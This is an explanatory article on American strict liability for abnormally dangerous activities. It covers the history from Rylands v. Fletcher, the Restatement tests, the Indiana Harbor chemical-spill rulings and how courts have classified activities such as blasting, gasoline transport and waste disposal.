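# Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activities in American Law

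## From Rylands v. Fletcher to the American rule on ultrahazardous activities

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is a rule of American tort law, the mostly judge-made law on when one person must compensate another for an injury. Anyone who engages in one of a few unusually dangerous activities, of which blasting is the standard example, must pay for the harm the activity causes, however careful they were. The rule comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s about a flooded coal mine. American lawyers first called these activities "ultrahazardous," and some courts still do.

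Most accidents fall under a different rule, negligence, which makes people liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. An influential early statement of the rule is the Massachusetts case *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), reprinted in Witt and Tani's *Liability for Unintentional Harms*. While beating two fighting dogs with a stick to separate them, Kendall backed towards Brown, who was watching, and hit him in the eye. The court held that Brown could recover only by proving that Kendall had not used ordinary care, meaning the care that prudent people would use in the circumstances. In 1881 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that the public gains from people being active, so "loss from accident must lie where it falls" unless there is a good reason to shift it to someone else.

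Under strict liability, a defendant who took every precaution must still pay for the harm if the injured person proves that the activity caused it. Some risk remains even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Strict liability shifts this residual risk from the victim, who bears it under negligence, to the person who carries on the activity.

Much of the American law on this subject is set out in Restatements, which are summaries of judge-made law arranged in numbered sections with comments. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, publishes them. A Restatement binds a court only once that court adopts it. The Institute has restated the rule on dangerous activities three times, first in 1938.

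### The flooded mine

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned an English textile mill and hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for it. Five old mine shafts, filled with soil, lay under the site and led down to abandoned workings. Thomas Fletcher, who was mining coal nearby, had already dug into those workings from his mine. When the reservoir filled in December 1860, the water broke through a shaft and ran into Fletcher's mine.

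Fletcher was suing the mill owners, but it was their engineer and contractor who had seen the filled shafts and failed to take reasonable care over them. The owners had not known about the shafts, and the law of the time did not make an employer answer for an independent contractor. The older claims of trespass and nuisance did not fit either. Trespass required immediate damage, and the water had arrived indirectly; nuisance required something offensive or continuing. The Court of Exchequer ruled against Fletcher two to one. Baron Martin, in the majority, objected that liability would make the owners insurers against the results of a lawful act on their own land.

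Six judges of the Exchequer Chamber unanimously reversed that ruling in 1866. Justice Blackburn wrote that anyone who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk and must answer for the natural consequences if it gets out. He allowed excuses, such as the victim's own fault or perhaps an act of God. He believed he was applying an existing principle that already covered straying cattle, a leaking privy and the fumes of an alkali works.

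The mill owners appealed again, this time to the House of Lords. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), Lord Cairns agreed with Blackburn but narrowed the rule. If water had gathered during a "natural" use of the land and drained into the mine by itself, Fletcher would have had no complaint. The mill owners were liable because they had put the land to a "non-natural use". Two earlier mining cases showed the difference. In one, a mine owner who dug out all his coal and let water seep into the mine below owed nothing. In the other, a mine owner who pumped up extra water, which ran into the lower mine, had to pay even though he had not been negligent.

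"Natural" could mean untouched by people or merely ordinary. Later English judges settled on ordinary for the place and its surroundings. Lord Moulton explained in 1913 that the rule required "some special use bringing with it increased danger to others". On that reading, whether the rule applies depends a good deal on where the activity takes place.

### The American reception

*Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) retells the account of William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of the mid-twentieth century, who described the response to *Rylands* in the United States as a pendulum. Massachusetts and Minnesota accepted the rule almost at once, but New York and New Hampshire rejected it in 1873, and New Jersey did so in 1876. The New York case, *Losee v. Buchanan*, arose from a steam boiler that exploded because of a manufacturing defect, and the court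 answered the claim with an appeal to progress: "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads." In the New Hampshire case, a train had frightened a farmer's horses, which bolted and broke a post, and the court refused to hold the farmer liable without fault. Prosser thought these courts had misread *Rylands* as imposing liability whenever anything escaped and did damage. More states rejected the rule after them, but opinion gradually turned, and by the 1930s close to half the American jurisdictions had adopted the rule or something derived from it.

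In *The Floodgates of Strict Liability* (2000), the legal historian Jed Shugerman draws on the state reports to argue that most state courts to consider *Rylands* had accepted it between the mid-1880s and the early 1910s, decades earlier than other scholars had thought. He counts fifteen states and the District of Columbia as solidly accepting the rule in that period, nine as leaning towards it, five as wavering and only three (New Hampshire, Washington and Kentucky) as consistently rejecting it. He says scholars missed this because they kept citing the same few north-eastern decisions.

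He explains this by pointing to burst dams. In May 1889 a neglected dam above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, gave way and killed more than 2,000 people. The dam held back a fishing lake owned by a club of rich industrialists, including Andrew Carnegie, and lawsuits against the club failed. Two months after the flood, the *American Law Review* recommended *Rylands* as the best answer to such cases. Pennsylvania's highest court had criticized *Rylands* in 1886, in a case about water polluted by a coal mine. In 1891 the same court held Carnegie's company liable without fault for damage from its coke ovens, and three judges from the 1886 majority joined the new ruling. California's supreme court had adopted *Rylands* in March 1886, a month after a severe flood.

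The early dating looks sound, but the size of the majority is less certain. Of the thirty-two states in the tally, fifteen firmly accepted *Rylands*, just under half. The majority depends on the nine that leaned toward it, including Louisiana, which is counted because of a drainage case from 1860, before *Rylands* was decided. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts Shugerman's chronology but points out that in some of these cases the plaintiff could have proved negligence or nuisance anyway, so the new rule made no practical difference. The flood explanation is weaker, because Illinois, Iowa and California moved toward the rule before the Johnstown flood, and Pennsylvania's court never adopted *Rylands* by name. Johnstown may have sped up a change that had already begun.

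### Explosives

Courts had less trouble imposing strict liability for dynamite than for reservoirs. Many had long held blasters liable without fault when rock flew onto a neighbor's land, since that resembled an ordinary trespass. They found it harder to decide cases where the shock wave alone caused the damage, or where explosives went off in storage.

In *Exner v. Sherman Power Const. Co.* (1931), the Second Circuit considered whether a company storing dynamite was liable for an explosion without proof of negligence. The company was building a hydroelectric plant at Bellows Falls, Vermont, and kept its dynamite, often as much as a thousand pounds, in a small hut by the river near houses, factories and a hotel. The dynamite exploded, killing three men and damaging Delia Exner's house more than 900 feet away. She proved no negligence, and her house was outside the distance within which a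 statute prohibited storage. Judge Augustus Hand still held the company liable. He conceded that blasting was more likely than storage to do damage, but saw no reason for a different rule, because in both cases a business was running a grave risk for profit. He reasoned that a business doing this, "useful though it be", becomes an insurer and should bear the loss, rather than a stranger whose only connection with the explosion was being harmed by it.

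New York held out much longer. Its highest court had decided in *Booth* (1893) that a blaster who threw debris onto a neighbor's property was strictly liable, while one whose blast did damage only by vibration was liable only for negligence. That distinction lasted until *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), which Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reproduces in full. Contractors digging a tunnel for New York City had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. The trial judge awarded her about $4,400, and $329 to a man whose car was inside for repairs. Neither had tried to prove negligence, so the lower appeal courts, bound by *Booth*, reversed the awards.

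Chief Judge Fuld overruled *Booth*. The judges of 1893 had worried that strict liability would stop owners from improving their land. Fuld replied that nobody was asking to forbid blasting, only to decide who should bear the cost of the damage, "the person who engaged in the dangerous activity or the innocent neighbor". New York courts had by then softened *Booth* by letting juries infer negligence from the damage itself, but a blaster could still escape liability by proving reasonable care. Fuld saw no reason to allow that, because blasting is dangerous no matter how carefully people do it. The court sent Spano's case back for a decision on whether the evidence showed that the blast had caused the cracks, which the contractors' expert blamed on poor maintenance.

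### The First Restatement

By 1969 Fuld could cite the Restatement, and almost every other state agreed with him about blasting. Francis Bohlen, the law professor who drafted the Restatement's sections on the subject, had less support in 1934. He wanted a general rule for dangerous activities, but most of his cases were about explosives. He admitted in a note to his first draft, but not in the published version, that apart from the blasting cases "only a comparatively few" decisions supported what he had written.

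One of the few was *Green v. General Petroleum* (California, 1928). An oil well blew out and covered a property 200 feet away in oil, mud and rocks. The company had used experienced workers and the best equipment, and nobody in the area had met a blowout at that depth before. The California court found no negligence but still imposed liability, without relying on *Rylands*. It reasoned that a person who deliberately does something knowing that it may injure another should pay for the injury it causes, "however carefully done" the act was. Taken literally, that reasoning would cover far more than oil wells. Bohlen also relied on a case about a burst water main in Duluth, where the court thought the whole community should carry a loss too heavy for one person, and on a Massachusetts case about the collapsing wall of a burnt-out building. Boston reads most of these opinions as steps towards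 making businesses pay for all the accidents they cause, as a cost of doing business.

The rule the Institute published in 1938 was narrower than that. Section 519 makes a person who carries on an ultrahazardous activity liable for harm from its "unpreventable miscarriage", even if they used the utmost care. They are liable only to people they should have recognized as likely to be harmed, and only for harm from whatever makes the activity ultrahazardous. The rule would therefore not cover injuries to a pedestrian run over by a truck full of dynamite that does not explode.

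Section 520 supplies the definition. Three things must be true of an ultrahazardous activity:

- it "necessarily involves a risk of serious harm" to other people, their land or their movable property;
- that risk "cannot be eliminated" even with the utmost care; and
- the activity "is not a matter of common usage".

The second element, that care cannot eliminate the risk, is the most important. According to the comments, explosives qualify because no precaution can make it reasonably certain that they will not go off. Operations that may run into conditions nobody can predict or guard against also qualify, a description that fits the blowout in *Green*. Aviation was another of Bohlen's examples. The comments also explain why negligence law is not enough. Carrying on an activity is itself negligent if the activity is so risky, and worth so little, that nobody should be doing it at all. Section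 520 covers activities that are worth having despite a danger that care cannot remove.

Common usage is a separate test, so an activity can be as dangerous as blasting and still escape strict liability if enough people engage in it. Bohlen's source for this test is not obvious, though his notes point to later English cases about purposes "not normal to the average man". Shavell, who thinks the requirement is bad policy, reviewed 163 American cases decided up to 1938, along with the main treatises, and found none that exempted common activities however dangerous they were. Courts had imposed strict liability for a farmer's cesspool and a derailed train. Shugerman does report a precursor, a New York judge who in 1895 distinguished a gas explosion from *Rylands* because gas was "universally used". Making common usage a fixed condition seems to have been new in 1938.

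Bohlen acknowledged in his draft that he was not restating *Rylands* itself, and his rule differs from it considerably. It protects anyone the activity foreseeably endangers, not only neighboring landowners. Neither section makes liability depend on whether the activity suits its surroundings, although Exner's house stood within a few hundred yards of the dynamite and Green's property was even closer to the well. The rule also requires that the danger be unavoidable. The reservoir in *Rylands* could not have met that requirement, because a careful engineer would have dealt with the shafts, so Fletcher would probably have lost under the American rule that descends from his case.

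Boston considers another, subtler shift the most important. In the older cases, the plaintiff had not proved negligence and did not need to. Under Section 520, courts consider whether care could have eliminated the risk, so a plaintiff can now lose by failing to show that no one could have prevented the accident.

Prosser objected in 1953 that the Restatement was broader than the English rule because it ignored location, and narrower because it required extreme danger that no care could remove. He said American courts had paid as much attention to location as English courts had. He later got the chance to redraft the sections.

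## The six factors of the Second Restatement, and two rulings on one chemical spill

Prosser became the reporter, or chief drafter, of the Second Restatement. His first version, in 1958, replaced "ultrahazardous" with "abnormally dangerous" and made a bad location a condition of strict liability. According to Boston, who has compared the drafts, Prosser told his advisers that the cases depended on an activity's danger in relation to its surroundings, a point he said stood out "like a sore thumb." A large store of gasoline is abnormal in a crowded city and may be unremarkable in open country. The First Restatement had imposed strict liability only on activities that would still be dangerous if people took the "utmost care." Prosser thought almost nothing except atomic energy would meet that test, so he substituted reasonable care.

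Prosser's advisers pointed out that nuclear fission is dangerous wherever anyone does it, so a bad location could not be required in every case. He could not find a definition that covered both atomic energy and a water tank in the wrong place, so he turned his conditions into a list of factors for courts to weigh. In 1964 he told the Institute's members that he disliked the list because it was so indefinite. They approved it anyway, and the Institute published it in 1977.

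Section 520 lists six factors:

- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their movable property;
- (b) a likelihood that any resulting harm would be serious;
- (c) an "inability to eliminate the risk" even with reasonable care;
- (d) how far the activity "is not a matter of common usage";
- (e) the "inappropriateness of the activity to the place" where it happens; and
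- (f) how far the activity's dangers outweigh "its value to the community".

Under the Restatement's official comment f, courts must consider all six factors. One factor alone is not necessarily enough, and ordinarily several must be present, but none is indispensable if others weigh heavily. The test is whether the risk is so unusual, in its size or its circumstances, that whoever creates it should be liable without any finding of negligence. According to another comment, factor (c) requires that some risk remain after reasonable care, not that the danger be impossible to remove by any conceivable precaution. The judge, not the jury, decides these questions.

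Factor (f) was the most disputed. Prosser included it because courts had not imposed strict liability on coal mines in Pennsylvania or oil wells in Texas, and he attributed this to the importance of those industries there. Opponents at the 1964 meeting replied that the reservoir in *Rylands* had also been useful, and that the judges had not taken its usefulness into account. The torts scholar Page Keeton argued that the whole point of strict liability was to make socially desirable businesses pay for the injuries they cause. Prosser answered that he would be happy to drop the factor but that the cases would not support doing so, and a motion to delete it failed. Keeton's argument seems the stronger one, since even Bohlen's version was meant for activities worth having despite their danger.

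### The leak at Blue Island

In January 1979 American Cyanamid, a major chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railroad tank car at its plant in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics and acrylic fibers, is flammable and highly toxic. The car was bound for a Cyanamid plant in New Jersey. The Missouri Pacific Railroad took it to the Blue Island yard, just south of Chicago. The yard belonged to the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, a small switching line, and a third railroad, Conrail, was to haul the car east from there.

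A few hours after the car arrived, workers saw liquid pouring from its bottom outlet. The outlet pipe had broken at an old weld. The valve that should have held the liquid back was open and missing parts, under a cover that Cyanamid had sealed at loading. By the highest estimate, about 5,000 gallons escaped. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours, and the state ordered the switching line to clean up the soil and groundwater, which cost the line $981,022.75.

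The switching line sued Cyanamid for that sum in a federal court, which applied Illinois law. The line claimed that Cyanamid was negligent in maintaining the car and strictly liable for shipping acrylonitrile through the Chicago area. It then asked for judgment without a trial on the strict liability claim only.

### The ruling for strict liability

District Judge Moran (1987), in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.*, awarded the switching line the full amount. He started with factor (e), which he called perhaps the most important. He read "inappropriate" to mean that an accident in that place was likely to do substantially more harm than the same accident elsewhere, not to mean careless. The yard adjoined a residential area, and the spill had threatened the local water supply. Because he relied on the location, he did not have to decide whether shipping acrylonitrile is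 abnormally dangerous everywhere.

On the first three factors, Cyanamid argued that railroads carry millions of gallons of the chemical safely every year. It also argued that the poor condition of its own tank car showed that reasonable care would have prevented this spill. Moran thought this second argument came very close to admitting negligence, and he would not let a defendant escape strict liability by proving its own carelessness. He also rejected the plaintiff's attempt to define the activity as shipping acrylonitrile in a defective car, because Illinois law required the activity to be dangerous even when nothing was wrong with the equipment.

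He found that this one was. A hidden defect or catastrophic weather can derail a train no matter how careful everyone has been. He accepted that spills were fairly unlikely, but a single spill could explode, give off poisonous fumes or contaminate the water, and 26 other cars in this train were carrying flammable materials. He reasoned that when one accident could do that much harm, the risk is high unless the chance of an accident is almost nil.

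Cyanamid argued that its shipments were in common usage because they happened almost daily. Moran replied that the test is how many people take part in an activity, and very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile. In weighing the activity's value, he counted only what it was worth to the community it had damaged. A court would be unlikely to call cement-making abnormally dangerous in a town with no other industry. A Louisiana court might have similar reasons to be lenient with chemical plants, but the suburbs around the yard gained little from a tank car passing through.

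The best argument for this ruling is that nobody had to find out who had damaged the car. Several companies had handled it, and Cyanamid insisted that one of the others might be to blame. Under strict liability, Cyanamid was liable either way, and would have been even if a tornado had overturned the car. Citing *Exner*, Moran added that it was also fairer for Cyanamid to bear the loss.

### Posner's reversal

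Cyanamid appealed to the Seventh Circuit, where Judge Richard Posner, a leading scholar of the economics of law, wrote the opinion. His 1990 ruling, reprinted in Open Casebook, uses *Guille v. Swan*, an 1822 New York case, as its model. A balloonist accidentally landed in a vegetable garden in New York City, and the crowd that rushed to rescue him trampled the vegetables. Nobody could then land a balloon at a chosen spot, so he had not been careless, but he still had to pay for the damage.

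Posner thought all six factors supported strict liability in *Guille*. An accident was likely, and it could have been terrible if the balloon had hit the crowd. Care could not have prevented it. Few people flew balloons, the city was a bad place to fly them, and the pastime did not seem valuable enough to offset the danger.

He then suggested taking the factors in a different order, beginning with (c). Where people can avoid accidents by being careful, negligence works well enough. Strict liability becomes useful when care cannot prevent the accident but some other change could. The balloonist could not have landed more carefully, but he could have flown outside the city, less often, or not at all, and making him pay for the damage gives him a reason to consider those options.

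Posner cited Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which compares the two rules by how well they encourage people to reduce accident losses. Courts in negligence cases seldom examine how much of an activity someone does, which Shavell calls the "activity level". *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of a driver who keeps to the speed limit on trips of little social benefit. A court would probably not hold that driver liable, even if the expected harm from the trips exceeded their benefit.

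Suppose, for example, that a trucking firm earns $1,000 from each trip after paying all its expenses, including the cost of every reasonable precaution. One careful trip in 10,000 still ends in a spill that does $15 million of damage, so the expected harm is $1,500 a trip.

- Under negligence, the firm owes nothing for these spills because it was careful. It keeps its $1,000 and continues the trips, although each one does, on average, $500 more harm than the firm earns.
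- Under strict liability, the firm must expect to pay $1,500 a trip. Each trip now loses $500, so the firm stops.

A firm earning $2,000 a trip would pay for its spills and keep operating. The example assumes that the firm could afford the damages and that nobody else benefits from the trips.

This argument did not help the switching line, because Posner thought carelessness had caused the leak. Acrylonitrile is not corrosive enough to eat through a properly maintained valve, so he concluded that somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car, whether Cyanamid, the Missouri Pacific, the company that owned the car or the switching line itself. He dismissed Moran's point about derailments as a "truism", since anything can happen. The switching line needed to show how likely a spill was when everyone took care, and nothing he had seen suggested that the danger was more than negligible.

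Neither judge had a figure for that residual risk. Moran's view fits the wording of factor (c), because care cannot eliminate derailments. But care cannot eliminate every accident in most activities, so Posner was right to insist that courts consider how much risk remains. Without that, the factor is of little use. His view that carelessness caused the leak is weaker support for his conclusion, because one careless accident is poor evidence of how often careful shipments go wrong.

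He also worried about how far the claim would reach. Acrylonitrile ranked 53rd for danger on a list of the 125 hazardous materials that American railroads carried in the greatest volume. The switching line's lawyer conceded that the same reasoning would make shippers strictly liable for the 52 materials above it, including gasoline, and quite possibly for the 72 below.

Moran had relied heavily on location. Posner replied that railroads run through hubs in metropolitan areas, and that Chicago's yards handled the third-highest volume of hazardous shipments in the country. Sending all such cargo around every city would be prohibitively expensive, if it were possible at all, and could even increase the expected harm, because detours are often longer or use poorer track. He added that the houses might be what was in the wrong place, and compared living beside the yard to building a home between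 the runways at O'Hare, Chicago's main airport.

Posner's last major objection was that the switching line had sued a manufacturer. Abnormal danger, he wrote, is a property "not of substances, but of activities". The relevant activity was carrying acrylonitrile by rail through populated areas. A company does not engage in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous when other people handle it, even if the company could foresee the danger. The defendants in *Rylands*, *Guille* and *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, a Washington case about a gasoline truck, had carried on the dangerous activity themselves. Posner doubted that chemical companies would study railroading to plan safer routes. He said there would be an argument for making manufacturers liable if they could avoid accidents by switching to a less hazardous chemical, but nobody had proposed a substitute.

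Cyanamid had done more than manufacture the chemical, since it had also leased and loaded the car and apparently agreed to maintain it. Posner acknowledged this, but held that the switching line had given up the point by not arguing it. He added that a company so closely involved already had a duty to take care, and that the threat of negligence liability might be enough to make it do so.

In the same ruling, Posner revived the negligence claim, which the district judge had dismissed so that Cyanamid could appeal, and sent the case back. He hoped the parties would settle their long-running dispute. In 1991 the district court refused to grant the switching line judgment on the negligence claim without a trial, because Cyanamid had offered some evidence that vandals or debris on the track had damaged the car. This is a problem for Posner's argument, which relied on negligence law to deter such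 accidents. Negligence law cannot do so reliably if the victim cannot prove which of several companies was careless.

### A sensible result from a doubtful test

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, Sykes (2007) criticizes the opinion on several points, including the refusal in 1991. He considers the outcome sensible but thinks the Restatement's factors are a poor guide to it.

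His main objection is that victims can also act to avoid harm, and they have less reason to do so if the law compensates them fully. Suppose, in the invented example, that all the expected harm falls on one warehouse beside the road, and that its owner could avoid it by moving, at a cost equivalent to $400 a trip. Under negligence, the owner bears the loss from careful trips and so moves, and each trip then produces a net gain of $600. Under strict liability, the owner can stay and collect damages, so the firm gives up trips that were worth making, unless they strike a bargain.

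A large residual risk therefore makes the choice of rule more important but does not show which rule is better. Sykes argues that this depends on whose behavior it is more useful to change. *Guille* is an easy case because no gardener would plan around stray balloons. For a rail yard beside houses, Sykes thinks any answer would be speculation, so he would keep the ordinary negligence rule.

Sykes is harsher about the last three factors. If a court can tell that a location is inappropriate, it can also tell that choosing the location was negligent. Suppose a rural route would cost the trucking firm an extra $300 a trip and reduce the expected harm from $1,500 to $200. A court that knew this could simply find the city route negligent. Posner made the same kind of comparison when he rejected rerouting. Factor (f) has the same flaw, because comparing an activity's value with its dangers is a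 way of deciding whether engaging in it is negligent. On common usage, Posner had assumed that very common activities are unlikely to be especially dangerous if people take care, and that uncommon ones can't be presumed to be highly valuable. Sykes finds no evidence for either assumption. Few companies build commercial jets, even though the jets are valuable, and people make many car trips for trivial reasons.

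These criticisms weaken the list of factors more than the activity-level argument. A court may be able to compare two routes without being able to judge how many trips a firm should run. Strict liability still helps with that second problem, provided that potential victims can do little to reduce the risk themselves.

Sykes would instead have decided the case on the ground that the switching line had accepted the risk. It knew that the car contained acrylonitrile, and it charged for the use of its tracks. It claimed that moving the chemical through a city was the abnormally dangerous activity, and it was taking part in that activity along with Cyanamid and the other railroads. At most, he argues, it should have been able to make the others contribute to the cost. The companies were also linked by contracts, so if they all understand the risks, their prices adjust to the liability rule. When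 shippers bear more of the cost of accidents, for example, railroads can charge them less.

Moran had rejected this defense because, he said, a railroad probably had to accept the shipment and the switching line could not have known about a faulty valve under a sealed cover. Sykes answers that the switching line could still charge for the danger, and that someone who knowingly accepts an abnormal risk need not know exactly how the harm will occur. His solution suits a dispute between companies in the same chain. It would not have worked against the 3,000 people forced to leave their homes. They had no contract with anyone and received no payment for the risk, so the court would have needed the six factors if one of them had sued.

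Rosenberg (2007), in *The Judicial Posner on Negligence versus Strict Liability*, notes that Posner's opinion became a staple of American torts courses. Levmore (2019), in *The Common Law and the Negligence Principle*, writes that Posner has influenced the choice between negligence and strict liability more than any other judge in the last 75 years. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) accepts that the opinion has been enormously influential, but calls its reasoning "deeply flawed" and argues that it has made courts too reluctant to impose strict liability.

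Posner is probably not the only reason courts give factor (c) so much weight. Boston reviewed roughly 100 decisions and found that courts often quote comment f's statement that no factor is essential, then rule against the plaintiff because reasonable care could have made the activity safe enough. Some of those rulings are older than Posner's. In 1987, an Indiana court called factor (c) the core of the rule, and Posner cited that decision when he proposed starting the analysis with that factor.

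## What courts have and have not classed as abnormally dangerous

American courts largely agree that explosives carry strict liability, but they agree on little else and have ruled in opposite ways on similar activities. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.*, Justice Matthews (1978) held two Alaska companies strictly liable for an explosion at their storage site, even though thieves had set it off. In *Gallagher v. H.V. Pierhomes, LLC*, Judge Rubin (2008) refused to apply strict liability to pile driving in Baltimore, although several other states treat it like blasting. Boston's survey and a teaching collection, Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, cover many of the other leading rulings.

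| Activity | State and year | Strict liability? | Deciding reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing explosives | Alaska, 1978 | Yes | Explosives always carry it | Matthews |
| Blasting | Maine, 2009 | Rule adopted, case sent back | Careful blasting can still do damage | Open Casebook |
| Pile driving | Maryland, 2008 | No | Minor damage, suitable place | Rubin |
| Fireworks display | Washington, 1991 | Yes | Care cannot remove the danger near crowds | Boston |
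| Fireworks display | Illinois, 1998 | No | Common, and valuable to the community | Boston |
| Hauling gasoline by truck | Washington, 1972 | Yes | Extreme danger despite care; fires destroy evidence | Open Casebook |
| Piping natural gas | Washington, 1984 | No | Care and regulation keep the risk low; common usage | Open Casebook |
| Gasoline tank beside a family's well | Maryland, 1969 | Yes | Wrong place | Rubin |
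| Gasoline tanks at a filling station | Virginia law, 1991 | No | Care can prevent leaks | Open Casebook |
| Disposing of mercury waste | New Jersey, 1983 | Yes | No safe way to dump mercury | Boston |
| Disposing of pentaborane, a highly toxic chemical | Virginia, 1988 | No | Precautions would have made it safe | Open Casebook |
| Holding phosphate slime behind earth dams | Florida, 1975 | Yes | Enormous damage if a dam broke, which care could not rule out | Boston |
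| Making bleach with chlorine gas | Indiana, 1987 | No | Care can keep the gas in | Boston |
| Spraying crops from the air | Washington, 1977 | Yes | Nobody can control the drift | Open Casebook |
| Burning fields after harvest | Oregon, 1982 | Yes | Dangerous despite care; the industry's value is irrelevant | Open Casebook |
| Target shooting | Illinois, 1995 | No | Care can remove nearly all the risk | Boston |

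### Why plaintiffs usually lose

Boston, who set out to suggest improvements to Section 520, reviewed roughly 100 decisions from the previous 35 years, with an emphasis on those after 1980. Plaintiffs rarely won. Judges usually concluded that reasonable care was enough, often with little evidence. He found no court that imposed strict liability after deciding that the risk or the likely harm was small. Common usage and location seldom decided a case, and value to the community almost never did.

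Courts have also read factor (c), the inability to eliminate the risk, in a way that favors defendants. In the gas pipeline case, the Washington Supreme Court held that "the risk" means the "high degree of risk" in factor (a), so the factor favors the defendant if care can reduce the danger to an ordinary level. That seems sensible, and Posner later took much the same approach to acrylonitrile. Several courts have gone further and treated safety regulations as evidence that people can carry on the activity safely. Others reason that negligence law already requires more care when the danger is greater, as it is with a gun. An Illinois court rejected strict liability for that reason after target shooters injured a bystander.

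Boston concludes that a plaintiff must in effect show that nobody could prove negligence. Some opinions come close to requiring this. In 1986 David Souter, later a US Supreme Court justice, rejected strict liability for chemical pollution in New Hampshire because the plaintiff had not shown that having to prove fault was a practical obstacle. Other judges inferred that a whole activity was safe because care would have prevented one accident. In the Indiana bleach case, the plaintiffs' own lawyer said that the chlorine would not have escaped if the company's fans had not blown it outside, and the court took this as support for its ruling. But the cause of one leak is little evidence of how often chlorine escapes from well-run plants.

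Even a large sample of published opinions covers only disputes that somebody thought worth fighting. Where the law is settled, as it is for blasting in most states, a company that cracks a neighbor's wall has good reason to pay without a lawsuit, so strict liability can compensate the neighbor without producing an opinion. The survey is good evidence of how judges respond when plaintiffs try to add a new activity to the list, but it cannot show how many injured people strict liability compensates or whether the rule changes what companies do.

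Courts have continued to apply the doctrine, although Boston thought in 1999 that it was near "extinction." In *Schuck v. Beck* (2021), the Washington Court of Appeals applied it to the handling of a chlorine tank and ruled for the plaintiff on that claim without a trial. The judges admitted that the question was difficult, and they discussed the plaintiff's other claims in case the state supreme court reversed that ruling.

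### Explosives

The storage site in *Yukon Equipment* stood on a large tract north of Anchorage that the federal government had set aside for explosives. In December 1973 four young men broke in and set off about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. The companies argued that they had stored the explosives in a proper place and served a real need, and that the court had to weigh all six factors before holding them liable.

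Matthews replied that they would probably lose under the six factors anyway, but that courts should not apply the factors to explosives. Weighing the degree of risk and the suitability of the place looked to him like a negligence inquiry, and more than a century of decisions had already settled the question. He said companies would still have good reason to choose safe locations, because an accident there would cost them less.

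Maine instead adopted the six-factor test in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009). A contractor working on a bridge replacement had set off more than 100 blasts, the closest about 100 feet from the Dyer family's house. The family found new cracks and a basement floor that had dropped by up to three inches. The state's highest court overruled its decisions from the 1950s, which had required proof of negligence, but left the trial court to decide whether this blasting was abnormally dangerous. Chief Justice Saufley objected that the majority had no evidence of what the change would cost Maine's economy.

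The majority counted at least 41 states that already had some form of strict liability for blasting, and most jurisdictions held blasters liable whenever they caused damage. New Hampshire still required negligence. Alaska's approach seems better for explosives, because making each plaintiff argue six factors adds little but expense if the answer is nearly always the same.

### Gasoline on the road and gas in the ground

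In November 1967 a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of gasoline broke away from a truck in Olympia, Washington, crashed through a fence and landed upside down on the road below. Carol House, who was seventeen, drove into the spilled fuel and died in the fire. The trucking company presented evidence that it had inspected and maintained the trailer, and a jury cleared it of negligence, but in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972) the state supreme court held it strictly liable. The court reasoned that hidden defects, other drivers or bad roads could cause a disastrous spill despite every precaution, and that the fire would probably destroy the evidence of the cause.

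Twelve years later the same court refused to extend this reasoning to natural gas. A contractor laying telephone cable had allegedly damaged a gas pipe. Seven years after the damage, leaking gas spread under frozen ground to Mark Brown's house and exploded when he tried to light a stove. In *New Meadows Holding Co. by Raugust v. Washington Water Power Co.* (1984), Justice Dolliver pointed out that buried pipes are not exposed to careless drivers or slippery roads, and that regulations require gas companies to test their pipes and investigate leaks. Gas was also in common usage, since about 160 million people used it at home. Justice Rosellini, dissenting, answered that pipes can be damaged by careless excavators, which was how this leak had allegedly started. The contrast between trucks and pipes rests on the judges' impressions, since nobody compared how often careful truckers and careful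 gas companies have accidents.

In *Siegler*, the Washington court applied both strict liability and *res ipsa loquitur* to the gasoline trailer. *Res ipsa loquitur* lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened, but only if such accidents do not ordinarily happen when people are careful. Courts in Minnesota and West Virginia refused strict liability for gas explosions partly because plaintiffs could use this rule. Maine's court reasoned the opposite way in *Dyer*. It said that damage to a house from blasting does not by itself suggest carelessness, because even careful blasting can cause it. The two grounds in *Siegler* are in tension, although they can both be true if carelessness causes most spills and the rest are still disastrous.

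How much risk care can eliminate depends on the technology of the time. In *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), pesticide from a helicopter drifted onto an organic farm, which lost its certification. The Washington court accepted that nobody could eliminate drift "with present knowledge and equipment." In 1938, Bohlen called aviation ultrahazardous because no one could fully control even the best-built airplane, which might crash on people below. He was judging the aircraft of the 1930s, and a plaintiff would find that view much harder to defend now.

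### Leaking tanks and dumped waste

A court can often settle factor (c) by the way it describes the activity. In *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon* (1991), the owner of a former filling station in Virginia had found gasoline in the soil. Four of the station's tanks dated from 1947, and the owner described the activity as storing gasoline in "moribund" tanks, which no amount of care could make safe. A federal judge, predicting how Virginia's courts would rule, answered that any plaintiff could make this argument. People can drive safely, for instance, but a plaintiff could call the activity speeding, which nobody can make safe except by slowing down. The judge described the activity as storing gasoline in underground tanks, assumed the tanks were sound, and found that proper maintenance could prevent nearly all leaks.

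Boston found that most courts describe the activity broadly, as "petroleum in tanks" rather than "leaking tanks," and that this usually defeats the strict liability claim. The claim can still succeed if the tank is in an unsuitable location. Maryland's highest court imposed strict liability in 1969 on a filling station whose tank leaked into a neighboring family's well, but in 1994 it declined to extend that ruling to every leaking tank.

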